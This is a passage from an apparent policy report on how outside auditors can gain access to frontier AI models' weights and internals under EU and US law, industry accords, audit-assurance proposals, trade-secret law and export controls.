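The Commission needs a reason to access a model, whereas the Code of Practice asks developers to invite outside evaluators routinely. The code was published in July 2025 and is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. The Code lists activations, gradients and logits as things evaluators might need, so it is more explicit about internals than Article 92. Under the Code, developers should also consider how each kind of access could threaten the model's security.

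The word "appropriate" weakens the Code's access requirement. Charnock and colleagues explain that appropriate access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which they match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a developer could follow the Code without letting outsiders see any activations. A developer that breaks the Code faces no fine for that alone, but it must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

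### A working model from social media

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to open confidential material to outsiders without releasing it. A delegated act setting out the detailed procedure came into force in October 2025.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video app recommends self-harm content to teenagers. The process has four main steps:

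1. The team applies to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. It must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding and show that it can protect the data.
2. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to make a formal request to the platform. The request specifies the data and how the team will reach it.
3. The platform can object within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger its security or its trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative.
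4. The regulator decides. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, which works much like a research data centre, and the team must publish its results free of charge.

This procedure would fix several problems with company-run audits, because the regulator chooses the researchers and the platform cannot refuse just by citing trade secrets. An AI developer under a similar law might object to releasing raw activations, but it would have to offer an alternative, such as running the auditor's probe itself and returning the scores.

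In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that anyone can see on the platform. A simpler part of Article 40 covers such data, so the case does not show how well the secure route works.

Article 40 would need changes to suit AI audits. It covers data about risks on platforms, and a researcher could not use it to demand a language model's weights. Eighty working days, or about 16 weeks, is too long for an audit that has to finish before a model's release. Under an AI version, the regulator could approve auditors in advance, as the Commission does with its standing list, and then decide only whether each request is justified.

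### State laws and federal proposals in the US

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

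SB 53 gives auditors no access to model weights and requires developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must explain the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years. Audit agreements could usefully copy this rule so that an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

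New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers. Neither law gives an auditor a right to examine a model's internals.

Congress has considered going further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) followed in July. Both are proposals, so auditors cannot rely on either for access.

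President Trump signed an executive order in June that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). In September, a group of advocacy organizations asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to keeping the process confidential. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot know whether government testers may look at internals or only query the model.

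### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
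- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- a board committee that receives reports from all of them

As Mascellino describes them, none of these layers entitles the auditor to see weights or activations. An auditor could reasonably argue that it needs to see some activations to assess a monitor that reads them, but the company could disagree.

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed that by December 31 they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They must have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. As Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore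 meet the deadline for hiring auditors just by signing a contract, a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open that the government may eventually turn its measures into law. A public promise can still have some legal force, because US consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might break that law, but one that hired a weak auditor probably would not.

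Desai (2026), in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, calls it a critical gap that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could make the same promise and get assessments of very different quality. For example, a firm might help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow audit of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai's company sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but her example is a good reason to have them.

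### AVERI's proposed levels

The most detailed answer to these objections is a January 2026 proposal, made before the accord and led by AVERI, which later helped run the secret-prompt test of Gemini. In it, Brundage and colleagues call for rigorous audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", including both model internals and company records. Auditors would get more access when an audit is broader or is meant to provide more confidence.

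The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, because confidence depends on how much the auditor has checked independently as well as on access.

| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice in January 2026, which relies heavily on information from the company | A starting point for all developers of frontier models |
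| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a look at the whole organization | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible, but worth piloting |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A stated level would make audits under the accord easier to compare. A customer could see whether an auditor had tested a company's claims or mostly accepted them. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as after a major update to the model.

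To protect auditors' independence, they recommend standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. A new body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

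The proposal has no legal force. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will create demand for audits. That might work for companies that want government contracts, but a developer willing to lose the business could still refuse an audit. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from it.

Civil society groups worry instead that badly designed audits could make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poor system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company that passes a narrow audit can advertise the result even if the audit ignored the harms that affect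 most people.

This criticism applies more to the accord than to AVERI's proposal. The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. Brundage and colleagues also include errors that harm users and social effects such as addiction to AI. Even their list will not help much if each audit covers only the parts the company finds convenient, so the auditor should have a say in the scope.

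### Do trade secrets prevent an audit?

Both US and EU law protect a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. The weights of a closed model easily qualify, and they stay protected when a developer shows them to an auditor under a confidentiality contract. Developers therefore need a good contract, but they can't cite trade-secret law as a reason to refuse an audit. Trade-secret law also doesn't override the Commission's powers under Article 92, although the Commission and its experts must keep what they learn confidential.

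A contract can restrict auditors more than trade-secret law does. The law generally lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to. An auditor who receives full logits can calculate a model's hidden width, so developers will want a clause against reverse engineering. A broad clause could also forbid ordinary interpretability research, which consists largely of working out how a model functions. A better clause would allow any analysis the audit needs but forbid the auditor to rebuild the model or share its design.

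Auditors who find a danger also need protection if they report it. US federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a model can be dangerous without breaking the law. EU law has a wider exception for people who reveal misconduct in the public interest, but it might not apply if the developer of a dangerous model has committed no misconduct. SB 53 protects certain employees of the developer who report catastrophic risks, but probably not auditors who work for another organization. An auditor's right to warn a regulator may therefore have to come from the audit contract.

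### When do export controls matter?

Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, and the developer may need a licence. An audit team with members from several countries could therefore face delays or have to leave some members out.

In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. Under such a rule, an American developer might need a licence before letting the Commission's experts handle its weights, even though Article 92 required it to give them access. Running the experts' code in the US and sending back only scores would make this conflict less likely.

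Export controls are a more serious obstacle for tests that involve weapons. If an auditor asks a model for help with a nuclear or chemical weapon, the questions and replies may contain controlled or even classified information. Government institutes with cleared staff are better placed to run these tests. A probe for lies about ordinary facts doesn't raise this problem, so a developer that cites export controls to refuse such a probe should have to name the rule and the technology it covers.
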